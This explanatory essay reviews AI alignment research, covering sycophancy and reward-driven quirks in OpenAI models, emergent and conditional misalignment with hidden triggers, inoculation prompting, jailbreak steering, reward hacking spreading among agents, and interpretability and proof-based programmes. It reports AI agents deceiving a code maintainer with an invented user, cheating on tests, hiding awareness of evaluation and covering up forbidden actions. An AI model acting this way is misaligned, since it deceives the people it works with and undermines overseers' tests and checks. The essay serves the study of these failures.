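Opinions differ on how well this has worked. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano, speaking at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF at the same event as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", and writes that models are learning to game their grading.

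Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a safety evaluation, then invented a second user to persuade the code's human maintainer to accept it. This is alarming, but it is not clear evidence against RLHF, because the agent was deceiving someone who could block its task, not a rater grading its answers.

These warnings are consistent with the 2023 defence, because Christiano already expected simple RLHF to run into trouble. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano now thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will work out a solution along the way.

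## Do repairs to a trained model remove a fault or hide it?

A developer who finds a fault in a finished model can prompt the model to avoid the faulty behaviour, train it further, edit its activations while it runs, or go back to an older version. Any of these can make the behaviour disappear from tests, but what remains in the model depends on which repair was used. OpenAI has described two faults in its own products in unusual detail, and each came partly from a reward that had looked harmless.

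### The flattering update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. By 27 April it was clear that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked good when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

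The tests before release missed this. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, as one would expect with a model that flatters people. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, and it relied on the good evaluation results and user feedback.

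The rollback certainly removed what the update had added, because the older model had never had that training. It also removed any improvements from the update, and it did nothing to stop the same reward from causing the same trouble in a later model. To prevent a recurrence, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, the company also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

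### The goblins

The other fault took months to explain. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed goblins and gremlins in some of its metaphors and asked for the check to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this very alarming.

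GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more, and this time OpenAI found a clue to the cause. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select in ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward it had used to train this personality favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem.

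OpenAI had applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training goblins also became more common in answers without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. A feedback loop probably explains part of this increase. The reward favours answers with goblins in them, some of those answers become training examples, and a model trained on them produces more goblins.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against mentioning them to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes a command that runs Codex without this instruction, for users who want the goblin references.

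Later models got a fix aimed at the cause, while GPT-5.5 got an instruction not to show the habit, a patch that left the habit itself in place. Such a patch is adequate for a habit as harmless as mentioning goblins.

### From insecure code to bad advice

Other habits that spread beyond their training are much worse. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code and never mentioned it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It mostly went away when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The model may therefore be learning what kind of assistant would write such code unasked. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*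 (2026), researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three repairs: mixing the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable. All three made models look much better on standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The researchers then added cues from the bad training data to the prompts. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. Many of the repaired models then gave misaligned answers again, and not only about code. Conditional misalignment is bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training context.

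| Repair | Model and bad data | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with a training cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diluting bad data to 20% of the total | GPT-4o, insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Diluting bad data to 20% of the total | GPT-4.1, insecure code | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 good examples afterwards | GPT-4o, insecure code | Near 0 | 0.41% |
| Prompts that give an educational purpose | GPT-4.1, insecure code | Near 0 | 7.1% |

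Diluting the insecure code in the training data mostly hid the misalignment. When insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time under the coding prompt. At 20%, it still did so 22.3% of the time. On the standard questions, the rate stayed under 0.4% at both levels, so a developer who used only those questions would have seen almost nothing wrong, even with the 90% model.

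Dubiński and colleagues also made a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was fine. After training on a mix with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Later training on good data worked much better. A rate of 0.41% is about ten times the rate on standard questions, but it is still low, and one could reasonably say that this repair removed most of the fault. Dubiński and colleagues describe less comforting evidence from larger experiments at Anthropic, where models had become misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

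Some apparent recoveries may also come from how researchers measure them. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of bad and good training. The models seemed to recover rapidly, but most of this effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for response length.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training data, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated this on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was gone.

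They suggest that the model already expects Spanish after such an instruction, so training does less to change its general behaviour. In line with this, only instructions that described the unwanted behaviour worked, and a similar-looking placebo did not. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. Inoculation is more principled than dilution because it rests on an account of why the bad behaviour spreads.

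But if the model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction, the instruction should bring the behaviour back. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that some prompts did this, including "You write insecure code", which they had not used in training. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts could do it too, such as one telling the model it is "maximally truth-seeking". The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

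Their oddest case mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 harmless-looking answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 answers shared an unusual format. When a question asked for that format, models trained on this data called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. When the test prompt included that instruction, the rate was close to 100%, well above the rate without inoculation. Putting "Never adopt any unexpected characters" in the test prompt also brought the persona back in some models. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run unless the test prompt closely resembled it.

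Developers don't usually train models this way, though. Anthropic uses inoculation in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning. It reported 75% to 90% less emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own false answers to trivia questions instead of another model's, misaligned answers under the exact inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and prompts that were only similar no longer triggered misalignment. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on examples that included reasoning, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1%.

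All three repairs often eliminate misalignment in ordinary use, and they can also lower it when a trigger is present. Dubiński and colleagues don't conclude that developers should abandon them, but they warn that a model that passes standard tests may still be misaligned. Their experiments used small-scale fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning, so the rates of misalignment in real products could be quite different.

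*Shallow Beliefs* used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B on coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The model became broadly misaligned, and an inoculation prompt during this training prevented that. Another attempt to inoculate the model, made before this training, used about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view in debates, but after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

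### Better inoculation, and a side effect of clean data

Several groups have since tried to find out when the suppressed behaviour comes back, or to prevent its return. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on five kinds of bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The trained model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% with that prompt.

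Kwon and colleagues then tried many other prompts and compared the model's activations just before each answer with its average activations on the training examples. The closer the match, the more misaligned the answers tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. In models trained on answers in capital letters, with an inoculation prompt that asked for capitals, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text, so text similarity was not a useful predictor there. A developer could use activations to choose which prompts to test, but would need a record of the training examples for comparison.

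*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) presents an improved form of inoculation. The method assumes that developers can find a few training examples without the bad behaviour, perhaps 5%. It repeats these until they make up a quarter of the training data, pairs them with varied ordinary prompts, and inoculates everything else. Unlike in standard inoculation, the model therefore sees good behaviour when the prompt hasn't asked for bad behaviour. In all six set-ups, less of the bad behaviour appeared under other prompts. Mistaking a bad example for a clean one did a lot of damage, while the opposite mistake did little.

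Dymkiewicz and colleagues' models still misbehave on request, so the researchers also tried tying the misbehaviour to a password, which a developer could delete from users' messages before they reach the model. This deliberately hides the fault, but it is much better than having an unknown fault, because the developer knows where the fault is and controls the trigger.

Others have worked on the trigger in different ways:

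- *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) puts the inoculation prompt back and trains the model to answer as it would without it.
- *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds examples in which the model reports on itself, which made related prompts less effective as triggers.
- O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a new token and taught a model, before its main fine-tuning, that bad behaviour belongs with that token. Misalignment outside the training topic fell from 41% to 17%. But ordinary inoculation did at least as well, similar prompts still brought the behaviour back, and the results did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model.

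Clean examples have a less welcome effect as well. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Another copy of the model, trained on these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. (Even number lists can carry traces of a model's habits to another copy of the same model.)

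They offer a simple regression model as an explanation. Suppose the strength of a trait depends on the task, with weight u, and on the trigger, with weight v, and the task is three times as strong a signal. Every poisoned example contains both, so training needs

3u + v = 1.

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. If training also favors small weights, it yields the pair with the lowest u² + v², which is u = 0.3 and v = 0.1. The task then accounts for 0.9 of the trait and the trigger for 0.1, so the trait barely appears when Michael asks for a story. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, so training on them pushes 3u to 0. That leaves v = 1, and the trigger now produces the whole trait.

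The same thing happened with inoculation. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of reward hacking with an inoculation prompt, and it gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. When they replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones under an ordinary prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt hardly changed. These were small models, but the result is a problem for anyone who audits training data one batch at a time, because a batch that does nothing alone can create a hidden trigger when combined with others.

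### Editing a running model

Developers can also edit a model's activations instead of its weights, as activation capping does. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested four such methods in *PatchBench* as repairs for particular jailbreaks. They collected 400 harmful prompts that open models had answered. For each one, they generated 19 harmful variants and ten harmless prompts with the same structure or the same alarming words. A good repair makes the model refuse the harmful requests and keep answering the harmless ones.

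These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU is a standard test of general knowledge.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless prompts answered | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 |
| AST, which always pushes towards refusal | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 |
| CAST, which pushes only on certain prompts | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |

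With CAST, the model lost almost nothing on MMLU but refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts that resembled the jailbreaks. Such a repair would pass the usual check for side effects, even though it partly replaces one fault with another. The damage isn't inevitable. AlphaSteer raised a small Qwen model's refusals of harmful requests from 40.1% to 92.5%, and the model still answered 94.2% of the harmless prompts.

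All four methods leave the original behaviour in the weights, so it returns if someone turns the edit off. The harmful variants were only paraphrases, translations and small changes in punctuation or spelling, so the evaluation was not adaptive.

Intervening during training may work better than repairing the model afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of directions in a model's activations that seems to carry broad misalignment. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while editing the weights afterwards left the model's disposition to misalignment in place. Adding the directions to a model that had not undergone the bad training produced misalignment, which is good evidence that they are part of the cause.

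### Rejecting a cheat in front of other agents

Agents can pick up bad behaviour from teammates without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so they could pass every test only by cheating. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated.

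Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Some of those 59 might have cheated anyway, since in a different experiment 33% of agents cheated with an empty record after reading that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted.

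Even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass a test that no honest solution passes. Vaid recommends testing whether deleting the cheat from the record helps. Warnings worked well if they came early enough. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 after two. Once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

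The weights never changed in these experiments, so the tendency to copy was there all along, and tests of single agents mostly missed it. The effect also weakened when agents no longer had the earlier conversation in their context. In the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so it is hard to say how often cheating would start to spread this way in real use.

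### How could anyone tell that a fault is gone?

Finding one trigger that still sets off a fault proves that the repair only hid it. Researchers cannot prove that a repair removed the fault, however many triggers fail, but they can make the search harder for a model with a hidden fault to pass.

Developers should test the repaired model with cues taken from the data that caused the fault, and compare it with a model that never saw that data, because some prompts bring out bad answers from any model. For example, the 0.41% rate of bad answers that remained after 10,000 good examples counts as a trace of the fault because the original GPT-4o gave none under the same prompt. A developer can run this test only after finding the bad data. OpenAI could have run it for goblins once it knew about the Nerdy reward, but not when the first few goblins appeared. People outside the company usually can't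 run it.

A model's own answers are much weaker evidence. Those of the Llama model that consistently praised reward hacking did not indicate how it would behave after further training. Reading a model's reasoning is not a safe substitute, because penalising visibly bad reasoning can make it less visible without ending the behaviour.

Further training is a more demanding test. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) measures how much of a behaviour a repair initially removes, how much returns after more training, and whether the model keeps its abilities. The extra training uses either the kind of data that caused the behaviour or ordinary reasoning tasks. A return after ordinary tasks is stronger evidence that the repair only hid the fault, because those tasks don't teach it. If the behaviour returns after more bad data, the model may simply have learned it again,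 so it would help to know whether it returns faster than a fresh model learns it.

After some repairs, the fault returns with further training, even on harmless data. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models that learned to refuse harmful requests through training guided by their own activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more help with harmful requests, one of them scored 0.09. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, it scored 0.83. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had ordinary safety training, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning, so safety training doesn't have to be this fragile. When harmful examples made up a fifth or more of the conversations, every model scored at least 0.66.

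*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites an argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a wrapper around abilities the model keeps. The review contrasts this with filtering dangerous material out of the data before a model first learns from it. Models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on data filtered for biological threats, still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 steps. This is about the best evidence anyone has that a language model lacks an ability. The result concerns specialised knowledge, though, and it's hard to see how a developer could filter out every example of a behaviour as common as flattery.

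## What have the principled research programmes delivered?

Some researchers thought that patching existing systems would never be enough, and spent years on more ambitious programmes to work out how an ideal agent would reason, explain everything a neural network computes, or prove a whole system safe. These programmes are now old enough to judge by the same standard as patches, based on their best results, whether any deployed system uses them, and what their leaders concluded.

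### Betting on mathematics

From 2013, MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, the theory of how an agent should reason and choose when it is part of the world it reasons about. The best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It deals with a gap in ordinary probability theory, which requires a reasoner to give every provable statement a probability of 1. For example, the axioms of arithmetic settle whether the billionth digit of π is 7, so the reasoner has to give that statement a probability of 0 or 1, even though someone who hasn't done the calculation should say about 10%.

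Garrabrant and colleagues treated a reasoner's probabilities as the prices a market sets each day for shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true. A slow but reliable program keeps proving theorems, which settles the bets. Traders are fast programs that buy or sell based on the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The market is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit it.

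Suppose the market keeps pricing statements like "this digit of π is 7" at 15 cents. A trader could sell a share in one statement, wait for a proof to settle it, and then sell a share in another. It would collect 15 cents each time and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, gaining an average of 5 cents per sale indefinitely. A logical inductor's prices can't be exploited this way, so they have to approach 10 cents for such statements, unless some fast program can predict the digits.

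Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can run such a market. It simulates more and more traders, and each day it looks for prices at which their combined trades could gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because traders' orders have to change smoothly with the prices. The prices eventually settle down and obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the market eventually prices each new one near $1 when it comes up, even if the proof is much too long to have been found by then.

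This is a beautiful result, but it describes only the long run. It puts no useful limit on how long the market takes to correct a mistake. The program is also far too slow for practical use, and no deployed AI system runs on it.

### What MIRI concluded

In 2017, MIRI moved most of its effort to a second programme, which it kept largely private. The programme aimed to find a basis for AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by gradient descent. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares couldn't tell whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had carried out the work badly.

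That verdict did not cover agent foundations, which continued on a smaller scale. The same update highlighted infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, and the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still the organisation's greater strength in the longer run. The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to work independently.

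One MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, still considers agent foundations a "slam dunk" for its time because many of its ideas became basic to how people discuss agency in AI. They also think a later research push was the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. Influencing a discussion is an achievement, but it's much harder to check than a reduction in cheating.

### Reading a neural network

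Mechanistic interpretability aims to "completely specify a neural network's computation" (*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, 2024), perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode. With such a specification, researchers could look for a hidden goal directly instead of waiting for the model to act on it.

One obstacle is that networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap. Many researchers hoped to separate them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions dᵢ and rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few of them,

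h ≈ Σ fᵢ · dᵢ,

where fᵢ is the strength of direction i. Training typically minimises

‖h − Σ fᵢ · dᵢ‖² + λ · Σ |fᵢ|,

so it rewards accuracy and penalises using many directions at once. Ideally, a researcher could then read an activation as something like "French", "legal text" and "negation".

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this method. The team found designs that reduced the error in the first term, but didn't know how small the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built on these directions would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. The method was good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, including a goal that researchers had hidden in a model.

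In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team would instead pick safety problems that models already show, try the simplest methods first, and judge its work by results on those problems. The paper's leading example came from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, its misalignment rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

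Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later, moving away from fully understanding networks and towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The need for partial answers had also grown, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and some had attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

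Translating activations into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training does not directly reward readable or true descriptions, and in principle the two copies could develop a private code. In practice, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases where the model thought it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

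According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. So interpretability has reached deployed systems, but in a form closer to a patch than to its original aim, since a monitor can flag a suspicious thought without explaining what produced it.

Some researchers think the field is giving up too soon. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by an OpenAI researcher, argues that a fix is more likely to keep working on future models if people understand why it works. In 2022, researchers traced one simple language task to more than two dozen attention heads, which together have over 1,500 channels. The essay reports that researchers have since explained tasks of similar difficulty with about six channels and neurons. But they did this in small models trained from scratch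 to be easy to interpret. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding the researchers could devise.

A commenter on the essay doubted that the goal makes sense, because a large model contains far more detail than anyone can hold in mind, and without checking all of it, nobody can rule out a hidden part that would overturn the explanation. Another defended the goal, arguing that tools that only detect bad thoughts become less useful once training rewards a model for disguising them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes work by the company Goodfire in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's error measure by only 2.9%. If a model's output depends mostly on a few active neurons, there is less to explain, though it isn't clear that this holds for the leading companies' models.

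### Proving that a system is safe

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024. Such a system needs a world model that predicts the effects of actions, a specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

For example, suppose an AI controls a tank's pump. The tank overflows at level 10, and the job ends when the tank is empty. In the world model, when the pump is running, the level rises by one each minute with probability 1/3 and falls by one with probability 2/3. The specification is that the chance of an overflow must be below 1%.

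The AI can prove this by supplying a certificate, a function of the level x such as

V(x) = 2^(x − 10).

V doubles when the level rises and halves when it falls, so its average after one minute is (1/3) · 2V + (2/3) · V/2 = V. V equals 1 if the tank overflows, so the chance of an overflow can't be greater than V's starting value, or V's average would have to rise. At level 3, V is 1/128, or about 0.8%, so the system meets the specification. The verifier only has to check one line of algebra, even if V was hard to find.

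The proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the level is really as likely to rise as to fall, the chance of an overflow from level 3 is 30%. Randomized smoothing had a similar weakness, since its proof was correct but covered too little.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped to show that a "gatekeeper" could check an advanced AI's output before it took effect, and to persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only with such a check.

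| Part of the original plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs | Expanded |
| Training specialised AI to use the tools | Cancelled, and its £18 million went to the tools |
| Demonstrations in areas such as power grids and supply chains | First phase continued, second cancelled |
| International agreement on gatekeepers | No longer the focus |

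ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains the first cancellation. Dalrymple had come to expect that ordinary AI models would soon have the necessary skills, and so thought it likely that no applicant would deserve the money. The other changes reflect worse on the original idea. A gatekeeper can do little about AI that people can use without one, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* acknowledges that fast progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

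ARIA now concentrates on using AI to prove that other software is secure. It is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. The programme has not reported that any advanced AI system is in everyday use with the kind of guarantee it set out to demonstrate.

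Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a different safe design called Scientist AI. As Dung and Mai describe it, the system would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals to pursue in the world. It would generate many theories and weigh each one by how well the evidence supports it:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) · P(theory | data).

Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Suppose the agent is about to delete some files. One theory, with 90% probability, puts the chance of serious harm at 1%, and another, with 10% probability, puts it at 80%. Scientist AI would weigh both theories, giving 0.9 · 1% + 0.1 · 80% = 8.9%, and would block the deletion under a 5% limit. A guardrail that used only the more likely theory would allow it.

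The long-term plan is to train such a system from scratch with new methods. Dung and Mai think researchers might be able to combine this with the usual way of training language models, but would have to do a lot of experiments to find out. They also point out that a provably safe system may perform too poorly for anyone to use.

### Would cheaper proofs help?

Proofs about software can be very reliable in practice. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann cites HACMS, a US military research programme in which formally verified components survived sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But the effort needed for a proof scaled poorly with the size of the system. Ammann expects AI to change this because it can search for proofs and certificates. A small, trusted program checks them, so nobody has to trust the AI that found them.

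Dalrymple adds that proof checkers are harder to cheat than tests. A coding agent can pass ten tests by recognising them, but a proof has to cover every possible input. Requiring proofs would prevent much of the cheating that coding agents do now.

It would also put more weight on the specification. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove it. The developer has to add that the output must contain the same items as the input. A complete specification is easy to write for sorting, but nobody knows how to write one for not harming people. Ammann accepts that people will have to check specifications and assumptions more carefully as proofs become easier to produce. One specification in the thesis limits the chance of harm compared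 with doing nothing, which raises the same questions about baselines as the penalties for side effects.

Proofs that are easier to produce should therefore help a lot with securing the computers that AI runs on, and with systems that have a clear definition of failure, such as pumps. They help much less with the general problem of giving an AI good goals.

### Theory for a different kind of AI

The main complaint against these programmes is that their leaders prepared for systems unlike the ones companies built. MIRI's 2017 programme deliberately avoided gradient descent, which companies later used to train every leading language model. Clara Collier, reviewing a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote that Yudkowsky had once imagined hand-coded AI, and that MIRI's argument hadn't changed even though modern systems learn from human writing.

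The MIRI employee replied that the argument never depended on how people built AI, because any system capable enough to transform the world would be hard to align, and one that developers trained without understanding it would be harder still. This is a reasonable defence of MIRI's warnings, which can apply to every kind of AI. It is a weaker defence of MIRI's research, because a method meant to replace gradient descent is useful only if somebody adopts it. Interpretability researchers studied the networks that companies were building, which is probably a large part of why their tools are the ones in production.

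Defenders of theory can reply that foundational work takes decades. Computer scientists were working on proofs of program correctness by the late 1960s, but researchers did not use such proofs to protect a helicopter until the 2010s. By that standard, it is too early to call a programme that began in 2013 a failure.

Theory has also supplied ideas that practical researchers use. Jessica Taylor's bound on quantilizers applies directly to picking the best of n answers, which developers already do. The formal work on shutdown drew attention to manipulation that compliance tests miss. These results are modest, but the programmes were also small. Soares counted only three to six people doing such research in 2022.

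### The hard bits

Soares argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that most practical research was not aimed at the main problem. Soares expects that an AI's abilities will at some point suddenly start working far outside its training while its good behaviour doesn't, and calls this the "sharp left turn". Soares compares this to evolution, which shaped people to have children, but people invented birth control once they became clever enough.

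Soares then asks how each plan would keep an AI pointed at a chosen goal after that. Training an AI to be truthful doesn't solve this problem unless truthfulness has some reason to survive when other trained habits don't. Another plan is to train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares thinks this might work until the first system invents concepts that the second can't read, just as understanding an ape's visual system well wouldn't help anyone follow a mathematician's thoughts. A third plan is to correct the AI's goals at every step of training, but an AI may gain many of its abilities in other ways, as people do from books.

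Soares presented much of this as conversations with imagined versions of other researchers, and admitted that these might be unfair to them. Little of anyone's work met the standard. Soares supported interpretability but thought researchers were aiming too low for it to solve the problem. At the pace of the previous decade, MIRI's kind of theory would need about a century.

If Soares is right, good results on present models are weak evidence that any fix will last, whether or not it is a patch. But Soares also expects little further warning before the turn, which makes the claim very hard to test. Because his argument would look the same whether current methods were working or failing, it should not outweigh all the evidence from current models.

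By early 2026, some researchers had become much more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January, Dalrymple, the leading advocate of guaranteed safe AI, cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. One reason was that current models, which companies had trained without safety guarantees, seemed better aligned than Dalrymple had expected.

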